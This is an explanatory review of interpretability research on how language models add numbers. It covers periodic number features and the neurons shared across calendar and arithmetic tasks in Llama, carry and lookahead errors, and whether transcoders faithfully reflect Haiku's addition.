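*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) showed that periods of 2, 5 and 10 are much more common than we would expect if they were a sign of skilful addition. They appear in the number vectors of every language model the paper examined, including some that are not transformers, and in older word vectors. They even appear in something that can't add, a plain count of how often each number occurs in a text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

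They therefore looked for stronger evidence than a peak in the spectrum, which shows how strong each period is. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a number's remainder from its vector. On their scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means always right. Probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer with about 300 million parameters. They scored near 0 on an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10.

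A small example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each number from 0 to 999 by a single value:

value = last digit + B × (the number without its last digit)

If B is 0.01, then 36 becomes 6.03 and 46 becomes 6.04, while 37 becomes 7.03. Numbers with the same last digit lie close together, so a probe can easily tell one last digit from another. If B is 20, then 36 becomes 66, 37 becomes 67 and 46 becomes 86. The last digits repeat along the line, and a linear probe can get at most 10.9 per cent of the numbers right, barely more than by guessing. Yet the strength at period 10 is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the last-digit term.

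Whether probes can read remainders from a model depends on the training text, the type of network and the training method. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the periods remained but the probes did no better than chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated texts, the transformer's score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. So models seem to learn useful remainders partly from the words around numbers. Probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance throughout, which is consistent with the failed search for neurons in Llama that detect these remainders.

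Training on addition alone can also produce remainders that probes can read, but only for long numbers. The tokeniser in these experiments splits long numbers into chunks of up to three digits. Each chunk of the answer wraps around at 1,000, with a carry into the next, so the model has to solve a modular problem. Sums that fit in one token never wrap around. In models trained on those sums, the periods varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and probe accuracy stayed near chance, although one run still learned to add pairs it had not seen. Most studies of addition in language models use one-token sums, so the circles in those models probably come from training on general text, as Zhou and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 also suggest.

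The choice of Fourier transform also affects what a spectrum looks like. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines small networks that learn modular multiplication and finds only a few frequencies when it uses a transform suited to multiplication. Earlier analyses had found a mixture of nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method than for addition. The paper attributes that mixture to the use of a transform designed for addition. The network represents each number as a power of a fixed base and adds the exponents, so it also adds on circles.

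Fu and colleagues argue that Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, among others, inferred too much from spectra. The criticism is only partly fair, because both groups also removed frequencies and showed that accuracy fell in the way they predicted. Fu and colleagues' own probes have a similar limit. Any method of adding could use a last digit that is readable from a number's vector, and even a model with perfect circles could use them only to look up the entry for 6 and 9 in a table.

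## Do open models share one addition mechanism across tasks?

The question "What month is six months after August?" has no plus sign, but a model can answer it by adding. August is the eighth month, so the model could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and convert 14 into February. It could also place the months on a circle and move halfway round from August without computing 14. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B computes 14 first, using neurons that it also uses for written sums.

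### Why a circle of months seemed likely

Small networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as rotations around circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also arrange months and weekdays in circles. But both models almost always failed at addition modulo 7 or 12 when the problem was stated in plain numbers, though we might expect them to be good at it if they used these circles for adding.

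An older result suggested that models represent months and other ordered items with the same features as ordinary numbers. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) described attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as 1 into 2 or Monday into Tuesday. Such heads appeared in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, they relied on ten features for an item's position modulo 10. The feature for 2 was present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "February", "second" and "twelve". However, the heads only add one, so they could not explain how a model adds six.

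### Where the model combines its inputs

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets (the numbers to add) of up to two full cycles. For comparison, they used written sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

To find out where the model combines the two inputs, they used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. During training, the method copies the part of the vector along these directions from one prompt to another:

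new vector = old vector + (part from the other prompt − part from this prompt)

It then adjusts the directions until the model gives the answer that the swap should produce. Suppose we copy from "three months after January" into "one month after July". Swapping only the starting month should produce February, swapping only the offset should produce October, and swapping the result should produce April.

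The table shows how often such swaps worked on new pairs of prompts when made just before or just after the MLP in layer 18. Each swap changed at most 16 of 4,096 directions.

| Task | Starting item, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Written sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

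After this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, as we would expect if the MLP had combined the month with the offset. The researchers trained the directions separately for each task, but the change occurred at the same layer in every task. Swapping one operand at a time was harder in written sums, possibly because the model had already begun to combine the operands.

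Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the token for the starting month, but at the last token they found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined its inputs. They searched only the five directions in which the vectors vary most, so they could have missed a fainter circle.

### Swapping results between sums and months

These findings show where the model combines its inputs, but not what it computes. Feucht and colleagues therefore copied results from one task to another. If the model converts ordinary totals into months, copying the result of "6+8=" into any question about months should make it answer February. Copying produced the expected answer at least 40 per cent of the time in each of the three calendar tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model correctly answers comparable questions by itself.

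Swaps in the other direction can distinguish between the two methods. If the model added months on a circle of twelve, totals of 3 and 15 would both give March, and the two results would be identical. But when the researchers copied the results from month questions into a written sum, the model answered 3 in one case and 15 in the other. It gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, for more than 60 per cent of the month questions, and it never answered with a month.

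Copying the result of "six months after August" unexpectedly made 114 more likely, as well as 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in calendar questions because the totals are always small. Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 would make both numbers more likely, since 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each circle.

The results for weekdays are less clear, perhaps because people don't agree on how to number them. The results of the swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, while a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation. The two numberings may agree, because counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, and a model that uses only the periods 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 10 from 0. But the researchers chose both numberings to fit their results, which makes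 weekdays weaker evidence than months.

### Right totals and wrong months

The model's accuracy also depends heavily on how large the total is before the model converts it to a month. This suggests that the model doesn't add on a circle of months, where "four months after November" should be as easy as "four months after January".

| Total | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
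| In the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| In the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

Many of these mistakes seem to occur after the addition. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying the result of its addition into a written sum can reveal the correct total, 30. Such copying revealed the correct total in 63 per cent of attempts on month questions that the model answered incorrectly.

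The researchers did not study how the model converts a total into a month. The model doesn't seem to use a general method for taking remainders, because it did worse on questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" than on calendar questions with totals in the same range.

### Steering months with circles from sums

If the model converts ordinary totals, it might represent those totals on the circles other researchers had found for written sums. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on written sums to read the sine and cosine of the total's angle at each period from 1 to 150. The signal was clearest at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and still strong but more spread out at longer periods. When they applied these probes to calendar questions, the same circles appeared, even though the natural periods for those questions would be 7, 12 and 24.

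They then used the probes to change the total. In "What month is four months after March?", the total is 7. To change it to 6, they would turn the period-2 circle from 180° to 0°, the period-5 circle from 144° to 72°, and the period-10 circle from 252° to 216°. They did the same at periods 20 and 50. If the model reads the total from these circles, it should answer June instead of July.

On average, steering moved the model's answers to the intended month, weekday or hour. This is good evidence that the tasks share a representation, because the probes were trained only on written sums. But steering required making the circles ten times larger than normal, and the results varied between prompts. Steering mostly failed for "three months after January" and mostly worked for "seven months after January".

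Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Such a strong push shows that later layers can read the circles, but at their normal size the circles may be only part of what those layers use.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that compute the total by measuring how much of each neuron's output vector lies along the directions that carry the answer. For written sums, 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP, scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers picked this threshold by eye. By the same measure, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28.

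The next table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers zeroed either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the same MLP. The calendar questions have offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in that MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
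| Written sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution in all four tasks. The experiments don't show that these neurons are enough for addition by themselves, because both experiments left every other layer intact. The model's accuracy also stayed well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answer.

The neurons matter for other wordings too. One prompt began with someone saying they had learned 24-hour time in the military, then asked for the time some hours later. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on this prompt from 86 to 48 per cent.

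When only the 28 neurons remained in the MLP, most of the additional mistakes on written sums involved two large operands. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods, which would help represent the size of large totals.

### How the neurons point to a total

The activity of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the total grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output vector lies mainly in the plane of the circle with the same period. We can picture the neuron as an arrow in that plane, with a length set by its activation and a direction that reverses when the activation is negative. The arrows of one cluster add up to an arrow that points to the total's position on that cluster's circle.

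For example, the sum for four hours after 18:00 is 22. On the circle with period 5, 22 is in the same place as 2, at 144°. If two neurons had arrows of length 1 at 0° and 90°, activations of −0.81 and 0.59 would produce a combined arrow at 144°. The real cluster for period 5 has six neurons, whose combined arrow points roughly in the right direction. The other clusters do the same on their own circles, so no single neuron has to represent 22.

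The cluster for period 2 has only two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. Setting both to zero made the model's answers less precise and raised the probability of neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This fits the idea that short periods correct small errors in an estimate.

Llama's gated neurons multiply a gate reading by an up reading. In calendar questions, 17 of the 28 neurons are "split": one reading depends mainly on the starting item and the other mainly on the offset. In the other 11, which are "mixed", both inputs affect both readings. One split neuron's gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up reading is high when the offset is 1 more than a multiple of 5. Both are high for the question "What time is six hours after 15:00?"

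Feucht and colleagues suggest that splitting the readings lets the model multiply its inputs, as the Clock algorithm requires. But all 28 neurons are mixed for written sums, so the split neurons are better evidence of how Llama adds six months to August than of how it adds 36 and 59.

### A different shared part from Haiku's

Haiku reuses a lookup feature for the last digits 6 and 9 when it completes the date of a citation. Feucht and colleagues found that tasks in Llama share a set of periodic neurons instead of a table of last digits. A table that accepted digits in either order would need 55 entries, about twice the number of neurons in this set. Each periodic neuron also covers more of the operand plot than a lookup feature does, and the model has to combine several neurons to get even the last digit.

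These neurons are general in that they contribute to many totals and work in several kinds of question. Goodfire suggests that training encourages such reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters for all its abilities. But every question in the study asks for a forward step in a familiar cycle, so each one is an addition problem in slightly different words. Feucht and colleagues didn't test backward steps, such as "four months before July", or questions about the distance between two dates. They also warn that their results may not apply to other models or other cyclic concepts.

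### Symbols, words and Python code

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested a wider set of neurons in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They presented the same calculations as written sums, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much patching them changed the answer, using only problems the model could solve.

They measured overlap as the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was greatest when each list contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell as they added lower-ranked neurons. The most important neurons are therefore more likely to be shared than less important ones.

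Naganna and colleagues tested the shared neurons by replacing the activations of all other neurons in the later MLPs of Llama 3 8B with their averages. Addition and subtraction worked almost as well as in the intact model when the shared set came from lists of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact, as in the experiments on layer 18.

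The shared neurons also seem to have similar roles in each format. Of the 784 shared neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B, 594 matched at least one type of heuristic. About 54 per cent had exactly the same types in all three formats, compared with 5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. On average, a neuron's types in two formats overlapped by 0.83. In a second table in the paper, the average is 0.70, compared with 0.32 for shuffled labels. The two tables differ most for operators with many unlabelled neurons, so the researchers may have counted those neurons differently in each table.

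For written sums, about 79 per cent of the labels describe the total, such as its digits or its range, and fewer than 4 per cent describe both operands. The evidence from Haiku was strongest for the reuse of a lookup feature and weaker for sum features, so this result provides some of the missing evidence on sum features. However, as in Nikankin and colleagues' study, the labelling method can make a neuron look more selective for totals than it is.

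Naganna and colleagues also looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions written in symbols, while using the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that such failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, rather than from different circuits.

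The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Both attempts had the same operands, so the copied activations may have contained the correct answer. It would be more informative to copy activations from a problem with different operands and check whether the model gives that problem's answer. The researchers describe a comparison with mismatched operands, but report no figures for it in the text. Their result does show that the model can use the same neurons' output in either format.

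Work on whole circuits supports a similar distinction between a calculation and its wording. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared connections between attention heads and MLPs in five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a noticeably different circuit to write the first expression in words without calculating it.

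Longer word problems fell in between, but the models solved only 11 to 37 per cent of them, so that result is hard to interpret. Kisako and colleagues also treated each MLP as a single unit, so two tasks that used the same MLP could have used different neurons within it.

### Is Llama typical?

Llama may depend on circles more than other models do. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find directions that control the answer in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images, then kept only the 11 closest to the Fourier features. Swapping along these directions had only 23 per cent of the full effect, compared with about 84 per cent for similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with Fourier features made the intended number the most likely answer in 52 per cent of attempts on Llama and in about 5 per cent on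 Gemma, which is close to chance.

Gemma's vectors also show circles with period 10, so again we can't tell from visible circles how much a model uses them. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama has a single token for every number in these sums, and that could account for some of the difference between the models.

Gemma shares information between tasks, but not always along the same directions. Juan and colleagues gave it additions and subtractions as text and as pictures, and tested whether directions learned on one task could control the answer in another. They scored transfer on a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 100 per cent is the effect of directions learned on the second task itself. Transfer between addition and subtraction scored 77 per cent when both were in text or both were in pictures. Transfer between text and pictures of the same operation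 scored 53 per cent, rising to 91 per cent after the researchers rotated and rescaled the changes to fit.

The numbers therefore have nearly the same arrangement in both formats, but along partly different directions. Juan and colleagues measured this in layer 43 of 48, just before the model writes its answer. Gemma could have calculated that answer the same way in both formats, or in different ways that produce similar representations of the result.

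## What do wrong answers and longer numbers reveal?

Most experiments so far used sums that models answer correctly. Wrong answers provide another test, because different faults in a circuit should cause different mistakes. Haiku makes no mistakes on the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, so the evidence comes from open models.

| Possible fault | Mistakes we would expect |
|---|---|
| The estimate of the total's size is off | Off by exactly 10, with the right last digit |
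| The model loses the last digit | Off by less than 10, with the wrong last digit |
| The model misreads its circles | Off by 10, and perhaps sometimes by 100 |
| The model forgets a carry | 10 too low, but only when the units add up to 10 or more |
| A heuristic is missing | Clustered on the operand pairs that the heuristic covers |
| The model can't recall the sum | More frequent for sums that are rare in the training text |

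Several of these faults can produce 85 instead of 95. A size estimate that is too low gives 85 if the last digit is still right. Misreading the period-100 circle can also give 85, because the shorter circles don't distinguish 85 from 95. So does the school method if we forget to carry the 1. To identify the method, we therefore need to know which sums lead to errors of 10, as well as how common those errors are.

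### Why is GPT-J so often wrong by 10?

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, GPT-J got 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong. It gave a wrong number in more than half of these cases and no number in the rest. Of the wrong numbers, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were exactly 10 too high, so at least 700 answers were off by exactly 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first tested whether GPT-J fails to carry. A carry is needed only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. But such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors. If missed carries caused most of the answers that were 10 too low, the difference should have been large.

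The result also counts against a size path that uses only the tens digits. For 36+59, the tens digits place the total between 80 and 98, so the path's estimate might be the middle, 89. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 10 too low. Answers would again be too low mainly on sums with a carry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the wrong answers to the last stage, where GPT-J turns its representation of the total into scores. The scores of the numbers from 0 to 198 most often rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

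They use the same downward slope to explain why GPT-J struggles with large operands, but this is less convincing because a constant slope gives the lower number the same advantage whether the total is 30 or 180. Either the slope must be steeper for large totals, or something else makes them harder.

Imprecise size features could also produce the same high scores 10 above and below the answer. Errors of exactly 100 might distinguish this explanation from addition on circles, because 95 and 195 lie at the same points on all four circles, while a rough estimate of size should almost never be off by 100. However, some of GPT-J's neurons promote answers with a period of 200, which could separate numbers below 100 from those above. A model that adds on circles might therefore avoid these errors too.

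### Are heuristics missing or too weak?

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model that adds with a bag of heuristics could get a sum wrong because too few heuristics apply to it. They took 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong, and counted the heuristic neurons whose conditions each problem met. The problems it got wrong met the conditions of more neurons on average, so the test didn't support this explanation.

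They then calculated how much the neurons together raised the score of the correct answer. The total was slightly higher for problems the model got right. They conclude that heuristics fail mainly because they are too weak, which can mean that a neuron is inactive on a problem it should cover or that it promotes the right answer too little.

The difference was small, and the measure leaves out competing answers. In an invented example, the neurons add 5 to the right answer's score and 6 to the score of a number 10 higher, so the model gets the problem wrong. It could get another problem right even if the neurons added only 4 to the right answer's score, as long as they added 2 to the competing answer's. Nikankin and colleagues don't report how far off the 50 wrong answers were or whether they clustered on particular operand pairs.

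All three models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study make more mistakes when the operands are large. Every account can explain this, since large totals may have less precise size estimates, weaker heuristics or fewer examples in the training text. A better test of recall would compare errors on sums that have the same total but appear at different frequencies in the training text, such as 50+50 and 47+53. Neither study compared its models' errors with how often each sum appears there.

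The two older models are much less accurate with larger numbers. With operands up to 300, Nikankin and colleagues measured an addition accuracy of 97 per cent for Llama 3 8B, but 30 per cent for Pythia-6.9B and 23 per cent for GPT-J. GPT-J had reached 80.5 per cent in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test with operands below 100, though they had also added an instruction to the prompt, which improved accuracy.

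They also found that the main direction for size in GPT-J's number vectors has a sharp break at 100. The model may therefore represent three-digit numbers differently, in which case features that add two-digit numbers might not work for larger ones.

### How tokens determine which features are useful

In all these experiments, each number fits in one token, so at the "=" token the model needs both the last digit and the size of the total.

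Gemma models read and write numbers one digit at a time. After "36+59=", the model first writes 9, then writes 5 in a separate pass. A "sum ends in 5" feature would not help it write the 9, but a feature for totals from 90 to 99 could promote 9 directly. In the next pass, a "6 + 9" lookup feature could promote 5 without any estimate of the total's size, so the model would not have to combine the two results at one position. If the first digit were off by one and the second were right, the answer would still be off by 10.

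Single-digit tokens could also let the model reuse each lookup feature for different digit places. The same 55 pairs of digits would work for units, tens and hundreds, provided that attention fetched the right digits. If a whole number is one token, a 6 in the units place and a 6 in the tens place are different properties of that token, so the model would need separate features for them.

Llama 3 models split numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 231234 becomes 231 and 234. They can add each group as a one-token sum, but may have to carry between groups. Grouping from the left also causes difficulty when numbers have different lengths, because 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and the token 123 then stands for 1,230. *The Lookahead Limitation* cites Singh and Strouse, who found that models do better at arithmetic when digits are grouped from the right.

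### Changing one digit of the answer

Even models that write a whole number as one token seem to have partly separate neurons for each digit. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes between digit pairs at one place, such as 7+1 and 1+2 in the units. The researchers then copied these neurons' activations from one three-digit addition into another. For example, copying the activations of the units neurons from 261+512 = 773 into 347+231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

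The table shows how often copying changed only the intended digit in problems without carries.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The hundreds neurons could be part of a size path like Haiku's. For three-digit totals, "the hundreds digit is 9" and "the total is between 900 and 999" are the same condition, and one of the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B matches that condition. Separate control of the tens digit is harder to explain with size alone.

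In another experiment on Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the units neurons from a sum with a carry, 347+415 = 762, into 347+231 = 578. If these neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. Across 200 such pairs of problems, answers like 572, with the new last digit but no carry, gained much more probability than answers like 582.

*Modular Arithmetic* concludes that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. That mechanism could be an estimate of the total's size, which would make an explicit carry unnecessary. But 582 is closer to the original total of 578 than 572 is, so an estimate alone would not explain why the tens digit stayed the same. The researchers also chose the neurons using only problems without carries, so they may have missed neurons that become important when there is a carry.

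### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. If so, a model that writes one digit at a time should have to guess the first digit of a three-digit sum only when the tens add up to 9.

To test this, the researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write numbers one digit at a time. Just before the models wrote the first digit of the answer, the probes identified its tens digit much more accurately than its units digit. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

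The next table shows how often the models got the first digit right, with 100 problems of each type.

| Type of sum | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens below 9, no carry | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens below 9, carry from the units | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens above 9 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens exactly 9, no carry | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Tens exactly 9, carry from the units | 77% | 81% | 100% |

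Mistral and Gemma have difficulty only when the tens add up to 9, as the proposal implies. Llama does not show this pattern, presumably because it writes all three digits as one token and has to compute them together.

Mistral and Gemma still do better than guessing. If they never carried, they would get every sum right in one of the difficult groups and every sum wrong in the other. They score above 70 per cent on both, so they must have some information about the units.

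*The Lookahead Limitation* also calculates how often a model with this limit should get the first digit right overall. It treats the 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely:

expected accuracy = (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 19 = 97.4%

This is close to the accuracy of Gemma (97.1 per cent) and Mistral (94.6 per cent). But the totals are not equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of 95 per cent. With a worked example in the prompt, Gemma reached 98.0 per cent and Mistral 97.5 per cent, which again suggests that they do more than guess.

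A rough estimate of size could cause similar mistakes. When the tens digits add up to 9, the numbers formed by the operands' last two digits add up to between 90 and 108, close to the point where the hundreds digit changes. A model that estimates size should make fewer errors when that sum is 108 than when it is 100, because 108 is further past that point. A model with only one digit of lookahead should make errors equally often on both. *The Lookahead Limitation* doesn't compare such cases, so its results fit both explanations.

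Llama 3 8B has the same difficulty when a carry crosses between tokens. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write 223 before 016. The hundreds digits, 3 and 6, add up to 9, so the last digit of 223 depends on a carry from the tens. On sums like this, Llama's accuracy for the thousands digit dropped sharply. It had no such difficulty when the chain of carries stayed within a single token, so the division into tokens seems to matter more than the chain itself.

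### Do models represent carries?

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied carries in newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using sums of three numbers with 10 or 12 digits. The researchers trained probes to read the incoming carry and a continuous quantity they call "carry potential", which rounds down to the carry. In the early and middle layers, probes could barely read the answer's digits. Their accuracy for the incoming carry fluctuated in the middle layers and peaked later, along with the other measures.

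A continuous carry potential is more like an estimate of size than a 1 that the model either carries or doesn't. But probes can't show whether the models use this potential.

Small transformers can learn to represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes one trained on multiplication problems with a space before each digit of the answer. The network represents the incoming carry at that space. According to the paper, this doesn't conflict with the findings on language models, because their training data never required them to learn a systematic way of carrying. The lack of a carry feature in Haiku's graph may therefore be due more to Haiku's training than to a limit of transformers.

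*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a set of problems that could help separate the explanations. It studies column addition that models write out step by step, and compares sums with no carry, one isolated carry, a chain of carries across every digit, or digits that misleadingly suggest a carry. Researchers could give similar sums to models that answer without written steps, and vary how close the totals are to a multiple of 100. If accuracy depended on that distance even when the tens digits always added up to 9, an imprecise estimate of size would be the better explanation.

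## How much of the lookup finding comes from the tool?

Haiku's graph for 36+59 contains lookup features but no carried 1. Both observations describe the transcoder, which Anthropic trained to imitate the outputs of Haiku's MLPs while keeping few features active. A table of cases such as "_6 + _9" suits that goal, so the transcoder might contain one even if Haiku's own neurons compute the last digit in a smoother or more distributed way.

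### How much does the transcoder miss?

Even Haiku's largest transcoder, with 30 million features and about 235 active per token, misses roughly a fifth of the MLPs' output. Ameisen and colleagues report its normalised reconstruction error as 21.7 per cent. For the 18-layer research model, the error is 11.5 per cent, with 10 million features and 88 active per token. These errors are averages over ordinary text, and the researchers give no separate figure for addition.

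In an attribution graph, the part of the model's computation that the features miss appears as error nodes, which have no traceable inputs. If Haiku did part of the addition in a way that a few features can't imitate, that part would appear in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

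The boxes in these diagrams also depend on human judgement. Lindsey and colleagues tried to group similar features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so they did it by hand. They limited the risk of choosing convenient groups by fixing the labels and groups before measuring any intervention. But addition is one of their successes, and they succeeded on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

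### Why would training favour a table?

During training, each feature adds a penalty that depends on how active it is:

penalty = λ × tanh(c × length of output vectors × activation)

Here λ and c are constants, and the length covers the feature's output vectors for all layers together. The tanh function rises and then levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly active one. The total penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

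Suppose a model finds the last digit of a sum without a lookup table, using 18 neurons. The first switches on when the two ones digits add up to at least 1, the second when they add up to at least 2, and so on up to 18. None of these neurons responds specifically to a 6 and a 9.

For 6+9, 15 of the 18 neurons are active. A transcoder that copied the neurons would have 15 active features on this sum, and an average of nine over all pairs of digits. A transcoder with a separate lookup feature for each pair would have only one active feature per sum. Both would imitate the MLP perfectly on these sums, but training would favour the lookup transcoder if it had enough features.

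The periodic neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama could produce the same result. If the neurons with periods 2, 5 and 10 responded only to the total, they would produce ten different combined outputs, one for each last digit. Ten sum features could be the simplest way to reproduce these outputs, but the parallelogram constraint applies to the transcoder's own features. So where the operands are still separate, the transcoder has to use something like lookup features, even if the model's gated neurons can multiply.

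A cross-layer feature can also skip steps with only a small training penalty. If it writes equally long vectors to four layers instead of one, the combined vector is only twice as long. Ameisen and colleagues show an example of skipped steps with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph has a path through seven Copenhagen features, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other along the way. The cross-layer graph hides this reinforcement because it reduces the Copenhagen features to a few in the first layer. Similarly, an early lookup feature could write out a result that Haiku computes over several layers.

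### A transcoder that memorises

Researchers call a substitute for a model mechanistically faithful if it gets its results in the same way as the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a small network for which a transcoder gives nearly the right outputs by a different method from the network's own. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

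The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it recovered these neurons almost exactly.

He then made one particular list much more common, so that it accounted for 5 per cent of the training data. This list, p, has a 1 in each of its first three places and a 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an extra unit for it:

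contribution to output = p × ReLU(k × (p · x) − b)

The term p · x adds up the first three numbers in the input. With k = 1 and b = 2, for example, the repeated list gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the unit writes a 1 in each of the first three places. If only the first number is 1, the unit stays inactive because 1 − 2 is negative. On the repeated list, this one unit is active instead of the three units that normally handle those places.

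The original network treats this list the same as any other. If the first number is lowered to 0.7, the original network returns 0.7, 1 and 1, but the extra unit writes 0.7 in all three places, because 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. Other units would have to correct the second and third numbers.

Such units form only with both a repeated example and a penalty on activity, and Olah found that the product of the two determined whether they formed. He could mostly prevent them by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original network does, a method he calls Jacobian matching. He doesn't recommend a perfect match for real models, because their neurons often represent several features at once, which produces small side effects that a transcoder should ignore.

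### What would this mean for "_6 + _9"?

The "_6 + _9" feature covers 200 written sums and is also active in citations and tables, so it isn't a memorised example in Olah's sense. A weaker form of repetition still applies to it, because there are only 55 pairs of last digits and each pair must recur far more often in the training text than most exact sums do.

In the toy network, each output depends on only one input, and the extra unit connects inputs that the original network treats separately. Addition is different because the last digit of a sum depends on both operands, so Haiku has to combine them somewhere. Olah's example gives us a reason to doubt that Haiku has a separate unit for each pair of digits, but not that it combines the operands.

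Olah gives one reason to expect only limited differences between a transcoder's computation and the model's. A transcoder has to match the model's internal state after every layer. Olah compares this to two sorting programs, which are probably the same program if their memory contents agree after every step. However, the 18 threshold neurons and the lookup table differ within a single layer, so both could match the model's state after that layer equally well.

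Olah also distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. Many separate features might describe a circle accurately but not simply. If so, the lookup features would be one of several faithful descriptions.

### Which interventions are real tests?

Ameisen and colleagues intervene on the model with a method they call constrained patching. It fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and lets the model run on its own only after that, so some of the results are unsurprising.

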